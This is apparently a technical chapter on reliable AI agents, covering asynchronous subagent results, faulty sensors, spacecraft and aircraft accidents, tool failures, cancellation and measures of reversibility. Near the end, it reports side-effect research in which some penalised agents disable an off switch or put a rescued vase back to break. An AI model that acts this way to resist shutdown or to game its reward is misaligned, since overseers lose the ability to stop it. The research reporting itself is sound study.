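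### When results arrive during the work

An agent may still respond incorrectly to information that arrives while it is working, even when races are prevented. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 200 tasks in which a main agent delegates work to subagents and continues while they run. The subagents work in separate copies of the files. A control program holds back each result until the task has reached a certain stage, for instance until the main agent has received another subagent's report, so that timing is comparable between runs.

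Each task contains one result that counts towards the response score. Half of the score depends on how the agent handles that result, and half on the final state. The handling half covers whether the agent makes the necessary changes, preserves work that is still valid, avoids prohibited changes and repeats the necessary checks. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra updated a research proposal correctly and preserved the original goals, but did not check its revision. The task had no prohibited changes, so the agent met two of the three handling criteria that applied. It received all the points for the final state, which brought its score to 83.3 out of 100.

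The nine agents' average scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues wrote a program with the right response for each event. These programs scored between 96.4 and 98.8, so the tasks are solvable. The results differed widely between types of event:

| What happens | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same report arrives twice | 8.6 |
| A subagent fails or declines its task | 12.2 |
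| A partial result arrives before the complete one | 21.3 |
| An authoritative result arrives late | 29.1 |
| Two results conflict | 31.2 |
| An outdated result arrives after a newer one | 40.2 |
| A result changes the scope of the task | 57.5 |
| An important result is delayed while resources are short | 60.7 |

Duplicate reports matter for the refund agent because a repeated message that a parcel has arrived should not trigger another refund. A score of 8.6 does not mean that agents repeated their actions in most such cases, because an agent also scored zero if it ended its run before the duplicate arrived, and it could lose points for failing to check its work. The types of event also used different tasks, so some of the differences between their scores may reflect how hard the tasks were.

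Zeng and colleagues also told three of the agents to rebuild their remaining plan after every result. This raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and required 7.5 to 10.2% more model calls. The researchers did not report whether the agents rebuilt their plans, so the gain may have been small because the agents ignored the instruction or because a new plan did not help.

Finally, the researchers compared asynchronous delivery with batched delivery, in which the main agent receives all results at once after every subagent has finished. The agents completed an average of 26.0% of tasks with asynchronous delivery and 29.7% with batched delivery. All nine did worse with asynchronous delivery, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points.

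The direction is consistent, but the cause is less certain because the subagents ran again for each mode, so the main agent sometimes received different results as well as different timing. In one scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer before a subagent had delivered one of the required plans, and the shutdown cancelled that subagent. With batched delivery, the agent received both plans and succeeded. Zeng and colleagues present this as an illustration of how asynchronous delivery can go wrong, not as proof that it caused the failure.

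## What should an agent do when its sensors fail?

In the double refund, both agents read an accurate record, and the trouble began between reading and paying. In other cases the reading itself is at fault. A sensor can break, freeze or drift, and a software tool can return an empty or wrong result. These faults leave different evidence behind:

| Fault | What the agent receives | Example | What can reveal it |
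|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nothing | A radio link drops a message | A gap in the series of readings |
| Late | A true reading of an earlier moment | The shop's record shows a dispute some minutes after the customer opened it | A timestamp |
| Frozen | The same value over and over | A camera keeps sending its last picture | The absence of the usual small variations |
| Biased | The true value plus a fairly constant error | A scale shows two kilograms too much | A second instrument or a known weight |
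| Spurious | A brief false signal | A jolt trips a contact switch | Its short duration, or a conflict with other readings |
| Inconsistent | Different values at different receivers | Two copies of a database disagree about a refund | A comparison between the receivers |

A late reading can be harmless up to a certain delay and harmful just beyond it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2023) constructs an environment in which the reward depends on a single choice, and the right choice depends on the starting state. With a delay of d steps, the agent learns the starting state just in time to choose. With a delay of d + 1 steps, it has to guess between two actions and misses the reward half the time.

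A faulty sensor can send different readings to different computers, which may then act differently even though they follow the same rule. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault. Suppose two flight computers each take the middle of three altitude readings and release a parachute if that value is below 510 metres. Sensors A and B send 500 and 520 metres to both computers. Sensor C has a bad connection and sends 300 metres to one computer and 700 to the other. The first computer takes 500 as the middle value and releases the parachute, while the second takes 520 and does not. The computers can prevent this by exchanging the readings they received and agreeing on one set before they take the middle value. This is harder if a faulty computer can also pass on false readings during the exchange.

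### Why a false reading can do more harm than a missing one

The door in the earlier example changes between open and shut with probability 0.1 at every step. If the agent has just correctly seen that the door is open and the next reading is missing, it can infer a 0.9 probability that the door is still open.

Now suppose that a reading does arrive, from a sensor that is right 99% of the time, and that it wrongly shows the door as shut. The usual belief update gives

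Pr(shut) = (0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92

The agent is now 92% sure of something false. It would have been better off with no reading at all.

A frozen sensor can mislead the agent for longer. If a door sensor freezes on "open", the agent treats each repeated reading as new evidence and stays about 99.9% confident that the door is open, even though the actual chance has fallen to 55% after ten steps. An agent that knew it had lost the sensor would also estimate 55%, and might go and check the door.

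In both cases the agent applies a working sensor's error rate to a broken one. If its model includes the sensor's condition, the agent can eventually infer that the sensor may be broken. A working sensor would show this door as open fifty times in a row in fewer than 1% of cases, whereas a frozen one would do so every time. But fifty steps may be far too long to wait.

### Learning when observations go missing

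Chen and colleagues also analyse an agent that never receives some of its observations. Each observation arrives with a probability of at least λ₀, independently of the others, and the agent knows when one is missing. They measure the agent's regret, which is the total reward it loses while learning, compared with the best policy that has to cope with the same gaps. With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps each, the regret of one of their algorithms grows no faster than

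⌈1 / −log(1 − λ₀²)⌉ × √(H³S²AK)

apart from constants, logarithmic factors and a second term that does not depend on the number of states or actions. The square root of K means that the average loss per episode shrinks as the agent gains experience. Missing observations affect only the factor in front. It contains λ₀² because the agent needs two consecutive observations to learn how an action changes the state. If 90% of observations arrive, the factor is 1. If half arrive, it is 4, and if 10% arrive, it is 100.

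A second algorithm uses the augmented state from the section on delay, which consists of the last observed state and the actions taken since. Its regret grows more slowly with the number of states and is about H⁴√(SAK) once there are enough episodes. The proof requires that fewer than one in A observations go missing, where A is the number of actions. With four actions, for example, fewer than a quarter can be missing. Chen and colleagues suspect that this limit is fundamental, because an agent needs about A attempts to try every action while it cannot see the state.

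An agent can learn efficiently despite gaps in its observations, but the theory's assumptions exclude most broken sensors. A broken sensor tends to stay broken, so its missing readings are not independent. It may also fail because of what is happening around it, when the agent needs it most. Chen and colleagues compare the agent with a policy that has the same gaps, so low regret does not mean that the gaps do little harm. The theory also does not cover false readings.

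### Comparing a reading with a prediction

An agent can test each reading against the value it predicted. Suppose a landing craft predicts an altitude of 100 metres with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and its altimeter's error has a standard deviation of 4 metres. If the two errors are independent, the gap between prediction and reading has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres. A reading of 118 metres is 18/5 = 3.6 standard deviations from the prediction. If the errors are also normally distributed, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about once in 3,100 readings.

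If a fault check wrongly flags about one in 3,300 good readings, an altimeter that takes ten readings a second would produce about eleven false alarms an hour. Designers therefore often wait for several suspicious readings in a row, which delays the response to a real fault.

The test can also barely detect slow drift, because the agent uses each reading to correct its next prediction. Suppose the agent moves its estimate halfway towards every reading and the altimeter's error grows by 1 metre per reading. The gap between reading and prediction then settles at 2 metres, or 0.4 standard deviations, and never raises an alarm. After twenty readings, the altimeter is 20 metres off and the agent's estimate is 19 metres off.

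Even when the gap between the reading and the prediction is large, the agent cannot tell from the gap alone which one is wrong. If the altimeter reads 118 metres, it may be faulty, but a gust may also have lifted the craft, or the ground below may lie 18 metres lower than on the map. In the last two cases, the reading is right and the model behind the prediction is wrong. If the agent then discards the reading, it loses the information that would have corrected its model, and the next readings will look even more suspicious. To decide which to trust, the agent needs other evidence, such as a camera image or a reading from a second altimeter of a different kind.

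### Voting, and failures with a shared cause

With three sensors for the same quantity, a computer can go by the majority. Suppose that each sensor answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the craft has touched down, and is wrong 1% of the time. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of the three are wrong with a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

which is about 34 times better than a single sensor. But suppose that one failure in twenty has a cause that affects all three sensors, such as ice, a jolt or a mistake in their common design. All three then give the same wrong answer with a probability of 0.01/20 = 0.0005. This shared cause adds more risk than all the independent failures together, and the vote is now only about 13 times better than a single sensor.

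More copies of the sensor would hardly help. With five copies, the probability that independent failures produce a wrong majority falls to about 0.00001, but the 0.0005 from the shared cause remains. Adding a sensor that works on a different principle can reduce that remaining risk, because it fails for different reasons.

With two sensors, a system can tell that the readings disagree but not which one is right. That can still be very useful if the system has a safe action to take when it does not know which reading to trust.

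### How the Remote Agent diagnosed faults

Spacecraft rarely have room for three copies of every sensor. Livingstone, the diagnosis component of NASA's Remote Agent, instead compared readings of different quantities, using a model of how the hardware fits together.

The model lists the possible conditions, or modes, of each component. A switch might be on, off, stuck on or stuck off. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that Livingstone tracked the commands the executive issued to predict what should happen next. Monitoring programs reduced the raw sensor data to simple facts, such as whether the camera had power. When these facts contradicted the prediction, Livingstone looked for a likely set of modes to explain them. It could then use the same model to suggest an action that would restore whatever the executive needed.

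Suppose the executive commands the camera to turn off, but the switch's position sensor still shows "on". If such a sensor fails once in 500 cases and a switch sticks once in 1,000, a faulty sensor is the more likely explanation. If a separate sensor then shows that the camera is still drawing current, Livingstone can attribute both readings to faulty sensors only by assuming two independent failures. The probability of that is 1 in 250,000 if the current sensor is equally reliable. A stuck switch explains both readings with a single failure and is 250 times as likely.

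In the two-day run on Deep Space 1 in May 1999, engineers simulated a stuck camera switch. The planner had scheduled the camera to be turned off after it photographed asteroids for navigation. The stuck switch made this plan fail, so the planner produced a new one that left the camera on. The engineers kept the simulated fault active for the whole run because the mission team worried about how switching the camera off would affect temperatures.

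The six-hour run that followed contained three more simulated failures. It also met a real problem that nobody had planned. Some supporting software did not confirm that the ion engine had changed state, and the Remote Agent stopped the startup sequence. Nayak and colleagues consider this the correct response. However, the Remote Agent's record of the spacecraft's state no longer matched the spacecraft, because the problem lay outside what the engineers had designed the experiment to handle. The mismatch turned out to be harmless and the run continued. (The section on uncertain outcomes covers what to do when a confirmation does not arrive.)

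The flight is only weak evidence of how well Livingstone handles unexpected faults, because the engineers chose the simulated failures and the one real discrepancy was not a fault that Livingstone could diagnose.

### False readings that triggered commands

NASA's Mars Polar Lander entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the probable cause of the loss was a false signal from a landing leg. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown so that the computer could shut down the engines. The legs unfolded while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and tests showed that this movement could produce a false touchdown signal.

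The software had a filter against such signals. It counted a touchdown as real only if two consecutive readings showed it, but most of the false signals in the tests lasted long enough to pass. The programmers had also intended the software to ignore any touchdown signal before a certain point in the descent. Because of a programming error, it stored the early signal instead. The probable sequence was then:

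1. The legs unfold, and at least one sensor gives a false touchdown signal for two readings.
2. The software stores "touchdown".
3. At an altitude of 40 metres, the software starts to act on touchdown signals, finds the stored one and shuts down the engines.
4. The lander, which is descending at about 13 metres per second, falls the rest of the way and hits the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

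The software used altitude to decide when to start acting on touchdown signals, but it did not use altitude to reject a touchdown signal while the lander was still 40 metres up. A majority vote among the legs would have given little protection, because all three legs jolt when they unfold.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can confirm this sequence. The review board had little doubt about it, but its chairman, Casani (2000), said in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* that other causes could not be ruled out. Before the landing, engineers had listed a false touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software and its tests reassured them. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) adds that the engineers knew about these signals, but no requirement or test plan called for checking that the software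 could withstand them. Nobody repeated the full leg test after the wiring was corrected.

**A working sensor and a wrong estimate.** The European Space Agency's test lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016, but data from its descent was available. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) summarises the inquiry board's findings. Schiaparelli's gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, and its software added up these measurements to estimate which way the lander was facing. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than the gyroscopes could measure, and they raised a flag to show that they had reached their limit.

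While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging to and fro. The engineers expected the flag to stay up for 15 milliseconds, but it stayed up for much longer. The resulting orientation estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees and showed the lander almost upside down.

The radar came on just under a minute after the parachute opened, when the swinging had mostly died down. It correctly measured the distance to the ground, and the software converted this distance into an altitude:

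altitude = distance × cos(angle from vertical)

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a true distance of 4 kilometres straight down would become an altitude of −3.9 kilometres. No check rejected an altitude below the ground.

The software compared the radar with the motion sensors, and for more than five seconds it correctly detected that they disagreed. But the designers had considered only radar faults as a cause. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without the radar, so the software eventually accepted the radar data and combined it with an incorrect estimate of the lander's orientation. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* explains that the software then released the parachute and fired the thrusters for three seconds instead of the planned 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

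The software misinterpreted a reading at the limit of the gyroscopes' range, and the engineers' model had led them to think such a reading would not occur. The inquiry board found no sign that the gyroscopes themselves had malfunctioned. The engineers' simulation left out the pulsing of the parachute as it opens at supersonic speed, and this pulsing alone could explain the fast swinging. When NASA and JPL later ran a more detailed simulation, the lander exceeded the gyroscopes' limit in a considerable number of cases.

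The board recommended simple checks, such as that altitude cannot be negative or drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. The estimated orientation was also impossible, because it had the radar pointing at the sky, where it could not have received echoes from the ground. The lander would also have needed a backup way to land, since detecting the error would not have slowed its fall. The board thought this was possible, using the radar itself to work out which way was down.

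In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an automatic system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a false reading. MCAS was meant to act when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became so steep that it could make the wing lose lift, or stall. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one.

A Lion Air aircraft crashed into the sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Mechanics had replaced its left sensor the day before, and nobody noticed that the new one had a bias of 21 degrees (Keneally, 2019, *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*). With that bias, a harmless angle of 3 degrees can appear as 24. The faulty sensor was the only one feeding MCAS, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport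 safety committee.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed with 157 people on board. This time both sensors worked normally at lift-off, but the left one failed shortly afterwards, according to BEA, the French air accident investigators. Fox Business' *Faulty Boeing sensor reading preceded 2019 737 Max crash* reports, citing Ethiopia's interim report, that the left sensor's reading reached 74.5 degrees and differed from the right sensor's by 59 degrees. Ethiopian investigators concluded in their final report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, that the most probable cause was MCAS's repeated nose-down commands, which were based on the false reading.

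Investigators still disagree about why the Ethiopian sensor failed. The NTSB, the US transport safety board, accepts the finding about MCAS but sees no evidence for the Ethiopian claim that electrical problems caused the false reading. Whatever the cause, a 59-degree difference between two sensors would have been easy to detect, and MCAS could have stopped pushing the nose down without determining which one was right.

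### Empty, wrong and failed tool output

A language-model agent has much the same problem with its tools. If a failed lookup returns a clear error message, the message shows the agent that it has no information, as with a missing observation, but if the lookup returns an empty list instead, the agent receives a false reading that looks normal.

Suppose 2% of the refund agent's lookups fail in this way, and the returns agent has already refunded half of the orders the refund agent looks up. Out of every 100 orders, 50 correctly return an empty list, and one more returns an empty list for an order the shop has already refunded. About 2% of empty lists are therefore wrong. If the refund agent pays $500 after each empty list, the shop loses about $10 per payment on average.

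The simplest fix is to make the tool return "lookup failed" and "no refunds found" as different results, along with the time it read the data. If the designer cannot change the tool, the agent can request the order's whole payment history. The customer has paid, so the history must contain at least one payment, and an empty result would indicate a fault. This check would miss a fault that hides only the refunds.

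Repeating a lookup is harmless and helps with brief failures, but neither repeating it nor using a second tool that reads the same database helps if the data itself is wrong. Three answers from the same language model about whether a record looks right are also far from independent, because they all depend on the same record and the same training.

Low scores for failed subagents in tests by Zeng and colleagues suggest that agents handle even open failures poorly. (Gaia2 also has a group of tasks with added noise, such as failing tools.) An agent told of a failure at least knows that something is wrong, so these scores are weak evidence of how well agents would notice an empty list that should not be empty. A test of that would need to return false but plausible output and record whether the agent checks it before acting.

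### Stopping, continuing with less, or asking for help

For a small robot or a refund desk, stopping is usually a good response to doubtful input. It also worked for the Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, because the spacecraft would keep coasting with its ion engine off and conventional software still ran its basic functions. A single command could shut down the Remote Agent without leaving the spacecraft uncontrolled.

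A lander cannot safely stop partway through its descent. Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its engines stopped, and Schiaparelli fell because its thrusters did. Switching off an engine is safe on the ground but not 40 metres above it, so the right fallback action can change within seconds. An aircraft cannot stop in the air either, but it can switch off a single function. If MCAS had switched itself off when the two sensors disagreed, the pilots would have lost its protection against steep angles but would still have had control of the aircraft. Designers therefore have to decide what each function should do at each stage of the task if its input fails.

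Where stopping is dangerous, the system has to continue with whatever information it can still rely on, such as another sensor, a timer or a prediction from its last good reading. A prediction is useful only for a limited time. In the door example, the agent's confidence falls to 66% after five steps without a reading. A robot can partly compensate by slowing down, so that less changes between good readings.

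A degraded mode needs its own design and tests. The Schiaparelli inquiry board considered planning for failures worthwhile even though the lander had no spare for most of its electronics, because its different sensors provided partly overlapping information. The lander's software forced the radar data into use, and the designers were right that the lander could not do without the radar. But they had no mode for continuing without the orientation estimate.

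Asking for help works only if somebody can answer in time and knows more than the system does. The final descent of Mars Polar Lander lasted about five and a half minutes, and a radio signal can take longer than that to reach Earth. Having two pilots on board did not save the 737 MAX. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer and did not understand what was happening as MCAS kept activating. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the failed left sensor also triggered a false stall warning, which shook the captain's control column while the crew was supposed to be correcting the automatic system.

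The refund agent should ask an employee to check the order whenever the refund list comes back empty. If a check takes $5 of the employee's time, it is worthwhile when the chance of paying $500 twice is above 1%. Since 2% of empty lists are wrong, each one justifies a check. The agent should tell the employee that the list came back empty and that lookups sometimes fail. If it only asks for approval of a $500 refund, the employee may look at the same empty list and approve the refund.

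## When can an action no longer be cancelled or undone?

If the refund agent asks an employee about an order before it pays, the employee can simply refuse. If somebody notices the mistake only after the agent has sent its request, the shop faces three separate questions:

- Can anyone still stop the command before it takes effect? The payment service moves the money some hours after accepting a request, so it may be able to drop the request in the meantime.
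- Can anyone restore the earlier state? Once the $500 is in the customer's account, the shop cannot take it out again.
- Can anyone offset the harm? The customer may agree to send $500 back, although both sides will have spent time on it.

Cancelling an action, undoing it and compensating for its damage are separate remedies, and one may be possible when another is not. Switching off a lamp takes effect too quickly to cancel, but anyone can switch the lamp on again. A robot that knocks over and breaks a vase cannot restore it, but the vase's owner may be able to buy another.

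### Defining reversibility

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action a in a state s as

φ_K(s, a) = the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to s within K steps of taking a

Whether an action is reversible can depend on how many steps are allowed for undoing it. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, one push against a wall takes at least 17 moves to undo, so it is irreversible within 10 steps but reversible within 20.

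*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds a limit on cost. In its example, a shopping agent orders an item in its cart. Returning a shipped item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. To get the item back in the cart before it ships, the agent cancels the order, searches for the item and adds it again, at a cost of 3. After shipping, the agent has to return the item instead of cancelling the order, which raises the cost to 12.

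The item may also become unavailable just as the agent tries to add it. The agent then has to search again, and this could happen any number of times, so no finite budget guarantees recovery. Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak budget, within which recovery can succeed, from a strong budget, within which it is guaranteed to succeed. They suggest that an action without an acceptable strong budget may need human approval.

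The model has no probabilities, so even a very rare failure can make the worst-case cost unlimited. Suppose that adding the item fails 20% of the time and each failure adds 2 to the cost. The cost of undoing a shipped order is then at most 12 with a probability of 80%, at most 14 with 96%, and at most 16 with 99.2%.

For practical purposes, an action is reversible if somebody can reach an equivalent of the earlier state with a stated high probability, within a stated time and at a stated cost. If the shop requires a 95% probability, the shipped order is reversible on a budget of 14 but not on 12.

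### What counts as equivalent, and who kept a copy

Restoring the exact earlier state may be the wrong aim if someone else has made changes since. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had a program edit a file, simulated a later change by a colleague, then tried to undo the program's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work every time. When the two changes were in separate paragraphs, a procedure that merged the versions removed only the program's edit. If both had changed the same line, the procedure left the file as it was for a person to resolve.

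The same thing happened in a database, where deleting a newly created table also deleted a row that somebody had added to it later, although the database then looked as it had at the start. In Git, a system that records versions of files, the documented way to undo a commit (a saved version) restored the files but lost the markers of an unfinished merge. This counts as a successful undo only if nobody still needs those markers.

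Whether an action can be undone also depends on copies the agent does not control and may not know about. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text, then reopened them with the browser's own restore function. In plain text boxes, the text came back in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In a more elaborate text editor, it was lost in all three. When the page itself had saved every change on the computer, the text always came back. An agent therefore cannot tell from the name "close tab" alone whether the action is reversible.

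If a company backs up its files once a day, restoring a deleted file that people edited constantly loses an average of 12 hours of changes. If it keeps each backup for 30 days, the deletion becomes irreversible when the last backup containing the file expires, even if the agent does nothing more.

An agent's undo function usually covers much less than the agent can change. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a program can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only sometimes reverse changes to the outside world. For example, according to *ChronoMem* (2026), Google's Agent Development Kit can rewind a session but not external systems. After such a rewind, the refund agent's context might contain no record of a refund that the shop has already paid. Rollback of any kind is also rare in research, and the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found it in only 27 of 435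 works.

### The point of no return

For a moving robot, the point of no return is a distance. Suppose the robot travels at v = 2 metres per second, needs L = 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes at b = 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

v × L + v² / (2b) = 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 metres

If an obstacle appears closer than that, a stop command can no longer prevent a collision, but it can still make it less severe. With an obstacle 1.2 metres away, the robot has 0.6 metres left to brake and hits it at about 1.3 metres per second. The robot may also be able to steer around the obstacle, so it has passed the point of no return only for braking.

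Halving the robot's speed reduces its stopping distance to 0.55 metres, about a third of the original distance. At the original speed, the robot takes 1.3 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers almost 2 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to start responding when they are still about 3.6 metres apart.

An aircraft's point of no return on the runway is a speed, called the take-off decision speed or V1. As the aircraft accelerates, it needs more room to stop and has less runway left. For example, if an aircraft accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 3, reaching a speed v and then stopping takes v²/4 + v²/6 metres, ignoring reaction time. On a runway of 2,160 metres, that distance equals the length of the runway when v is 72 metres per second. If the aircraft started braking above that speed, it would run off the end. Real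 calculations also allow for reaction time, the aircraft's weight and the condition of the runway. V1 is also set so that the aircraft can still take off if one engine fails after that speed, so the crew normally continues.

An agent can no longer cancel a message once it has been delivered. Some email programs let the sender undo a message for a few seconds by delaying its delivery. If the program holds the message for 10 seconds and a cancel command takes 2 seconds to arrive, the agent has 8 seconds to decide, so a model that reasons for half a minute will be too late. If the agent deletes the message after the recipient has read it, she will still know what it said.

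### Why a cancel command races with the action

A cancel command is a separate message that starts later than the action it is meant to stop. It works only if it reaches the program carrying out the action before the point of no return. *Sema Code* (2026), which describes software for running coding agents, distinguishes four phases in which an interrupt can arrive:

1. After the model has chosen its tool calls but before any of them starts, the software can drop them all.
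2. Just before a particular call starts, it can skip that call, but earlier calls may already have taken effect.
3. While a tool is running, the result depends on the tool.
4. After all the tools have finished, an interrupt can prevent only further steps.

The third phase causes the most trouble. The agent software in *Agentao* (2026) passes a cancellation only to the tools that support it, so it may not stop the others. According to *Airlock* (2026), the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets the receiver of a cancel command ignore it.

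*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports tests of a stop signal in a harness, the program that runs the loop around a model. In all three trials, sending the signal during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and had its full effect. An agent that relied on that message might well issue the same command again. Three trials in one mode of one program do not show how common this is, but Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, also found that a cancelled run can still have an effect after the caller has seen it stop.

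A harness can check for a stop signal once per step, which is cheap but may let a tool start after the signal has arrived. If it checks before every tool call and every new request to the model, it prevents this at the cost of more checks. Neither method stops a tool that is already running. (The next section covers what an agent should do when it does not know whether an action took effect.)

### When stopping halfway is worse than finishing

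Even a cancel command that arrives in time to interrupt an action can do harm. Suppose a coding agent is renaming a function that 40 files use, and a user stops it after 20. The program worked before the change and would have worked after it, but now it fails because half the files use the old name and half use the new one. The user would have been better off letting the agent finish or having it change the first 20 files back.

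An interrupted action can also block others. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, killing a run just after it had acquired its lock, but before it could handle a stop signal, left the lock in place and a command still running. Similarly, if somebody stops the refund agent after it has marked an order "refund in progress" but before it pays, the returns agent will not pay either, and the customer gets nothing.

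Stopping can also be dangerous, as it is for a lander during its descent. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car on a winding road, where at any moment doing nothing would result in a crash. Depending on the stage of the action, a cancel command may therefore have to make the system finish or go back instead of stopping. Going back may take a sequence of compensating actions, which the next section covers.

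### Measuring what an action makes unreachable

By 2007, according to Grinsztajn and colleagues, researchers were already estimating which actions a robot could reverse, so that it could avoid the others. Krakovna and colleagues came to reversibility through research on side effects, the unnecessary changes an agent makes while doing its task. They wanted an agent to avoid breaking a vase on its way across a room without anyone having to list vases among the things to avoid. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

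total reward = task reward − β × d(c; b)

Here c is the current state, b is a baseline state, d measures how far c is from b, and β is the weight of the penalty. The agent may still take a penalized action, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, if the reward is large enough.

The simplest version of d measures how hard it is to get back from c to b. But it reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead compares everything the agent could have reached from b with what it can still reach from c:

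d(c; b) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(c; x), 0)

R(b; x) is the reachability of state x from b, which in its simplest form is the highest probability of ever reaching x from b. The sum adds the losses over all states x, and dividing by the number of states |S| gives the average loss.

Three vases that are each either whole or broken have eight possible states. While all three are whole, the agent can reach all eight, because it can break any of them. Breaking one makes four of the states unreachable, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. The penalty is 0.75 for breaking two and 0.875 for breaking all three, so it rises with each broken vase, but by less each time. With a hundred vases, breaking the first would still add 0.5, and breaking the other 99 would add slightly less than 0.5 in total. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this.

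The choice of baseline matters as much. They tested three baselines in small grid worlds:

- The starting state. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. With this baseline and relative reachability, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because a meal is irreversible too.
- The state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In another world, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt. With some versions of the penalty, it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have done without the agent.
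- The state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With relative reachability, this baseline avoided both kinds of behaviour and also kept the agent from pushing a box into a corner, where it would have been stuck.

In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end its run early. With the second baseline, versions that penalised only losses of reachability disabled the switch, but versions that penalised any change in reachability did not. A measure that protects the agent's ability to undo its actions can therefore give it a reason to prevent people from stopping it.

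These experiments used a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the agent tracked reachability between all pairs of states it had encountered. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation is impractical in environments more complex than a grid world.

### Learning which actions can be undone

An agent can also learn from experience whether it will be able to return to its starting state. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu et al., 2017) trains one policy to do the task and a second to return to that state. Before each action, the second policy estimates how well it could still reset the environment afterwards. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, this estimate is the probability of success. If the estimate is too low, the agent skips the action and the second policy takes over.

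In a small grid world, raising the required value from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah that could run off a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and ended with a higher reward.

However, the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether a robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass. All the experiments were in simulation, where mistakes do no damage.

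**Learning from the order of events.** Grinsztajn and colleagues use a simpler signal, the order in which an agent observes things. If an agent sometimes sees a whole vase before a broken one but never the reverse, breaking the vase is probably irreversible. They train a neural network to predict which of two observations from the agent's experience came first. A confident prediction suggests that the change is hard to reverse. The agent can then receive a penalty for such changes, or a filter can reject the actions that lead to them.

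In one test, the filter rejected unsuitable moves from a random policy balancing a pole on a cart. The pole stayed up apparently indefinitely, in runs of up to 50,000 steps, while two standard learning agents reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. In another test, an agent had to cross a garden without spoiling the grass. With the filter, it learned more slowly but never stepped on the grass. However, the filter had learned from earlier random walks, during which an agent on a real lawn would have damaged the grass.

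The order of events does not prove that an action is irreversible. If the refund agent always reads the order before it writes to the customer, the network may wrongly predict that the agent cannot go back to reading. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by training on varied behaviour. They also prove that if a policy takes every available action with a probability of at least ρ, an action that it can reverse in K steps has a score of at least ρ^K / 2. A score below this threshold therefore rules out a reversal in K steps. But for ρ = 0.1 and the 17 moves in Sokoban, the threshold is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to estimate from experience. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than this guarantee is.

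Later work has built on both methods. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states so the agent can ask for help. *Learning to Undo* (2025) uses the order of events to score individual actions and combines this scoring with rollback.

If engineers have written down what every action does, a planner can search for a sequence of actions that undoes a given one. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) reports that deciding whether one fixed sequence of limited length will always undo a given action is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

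### Classes for tool calls

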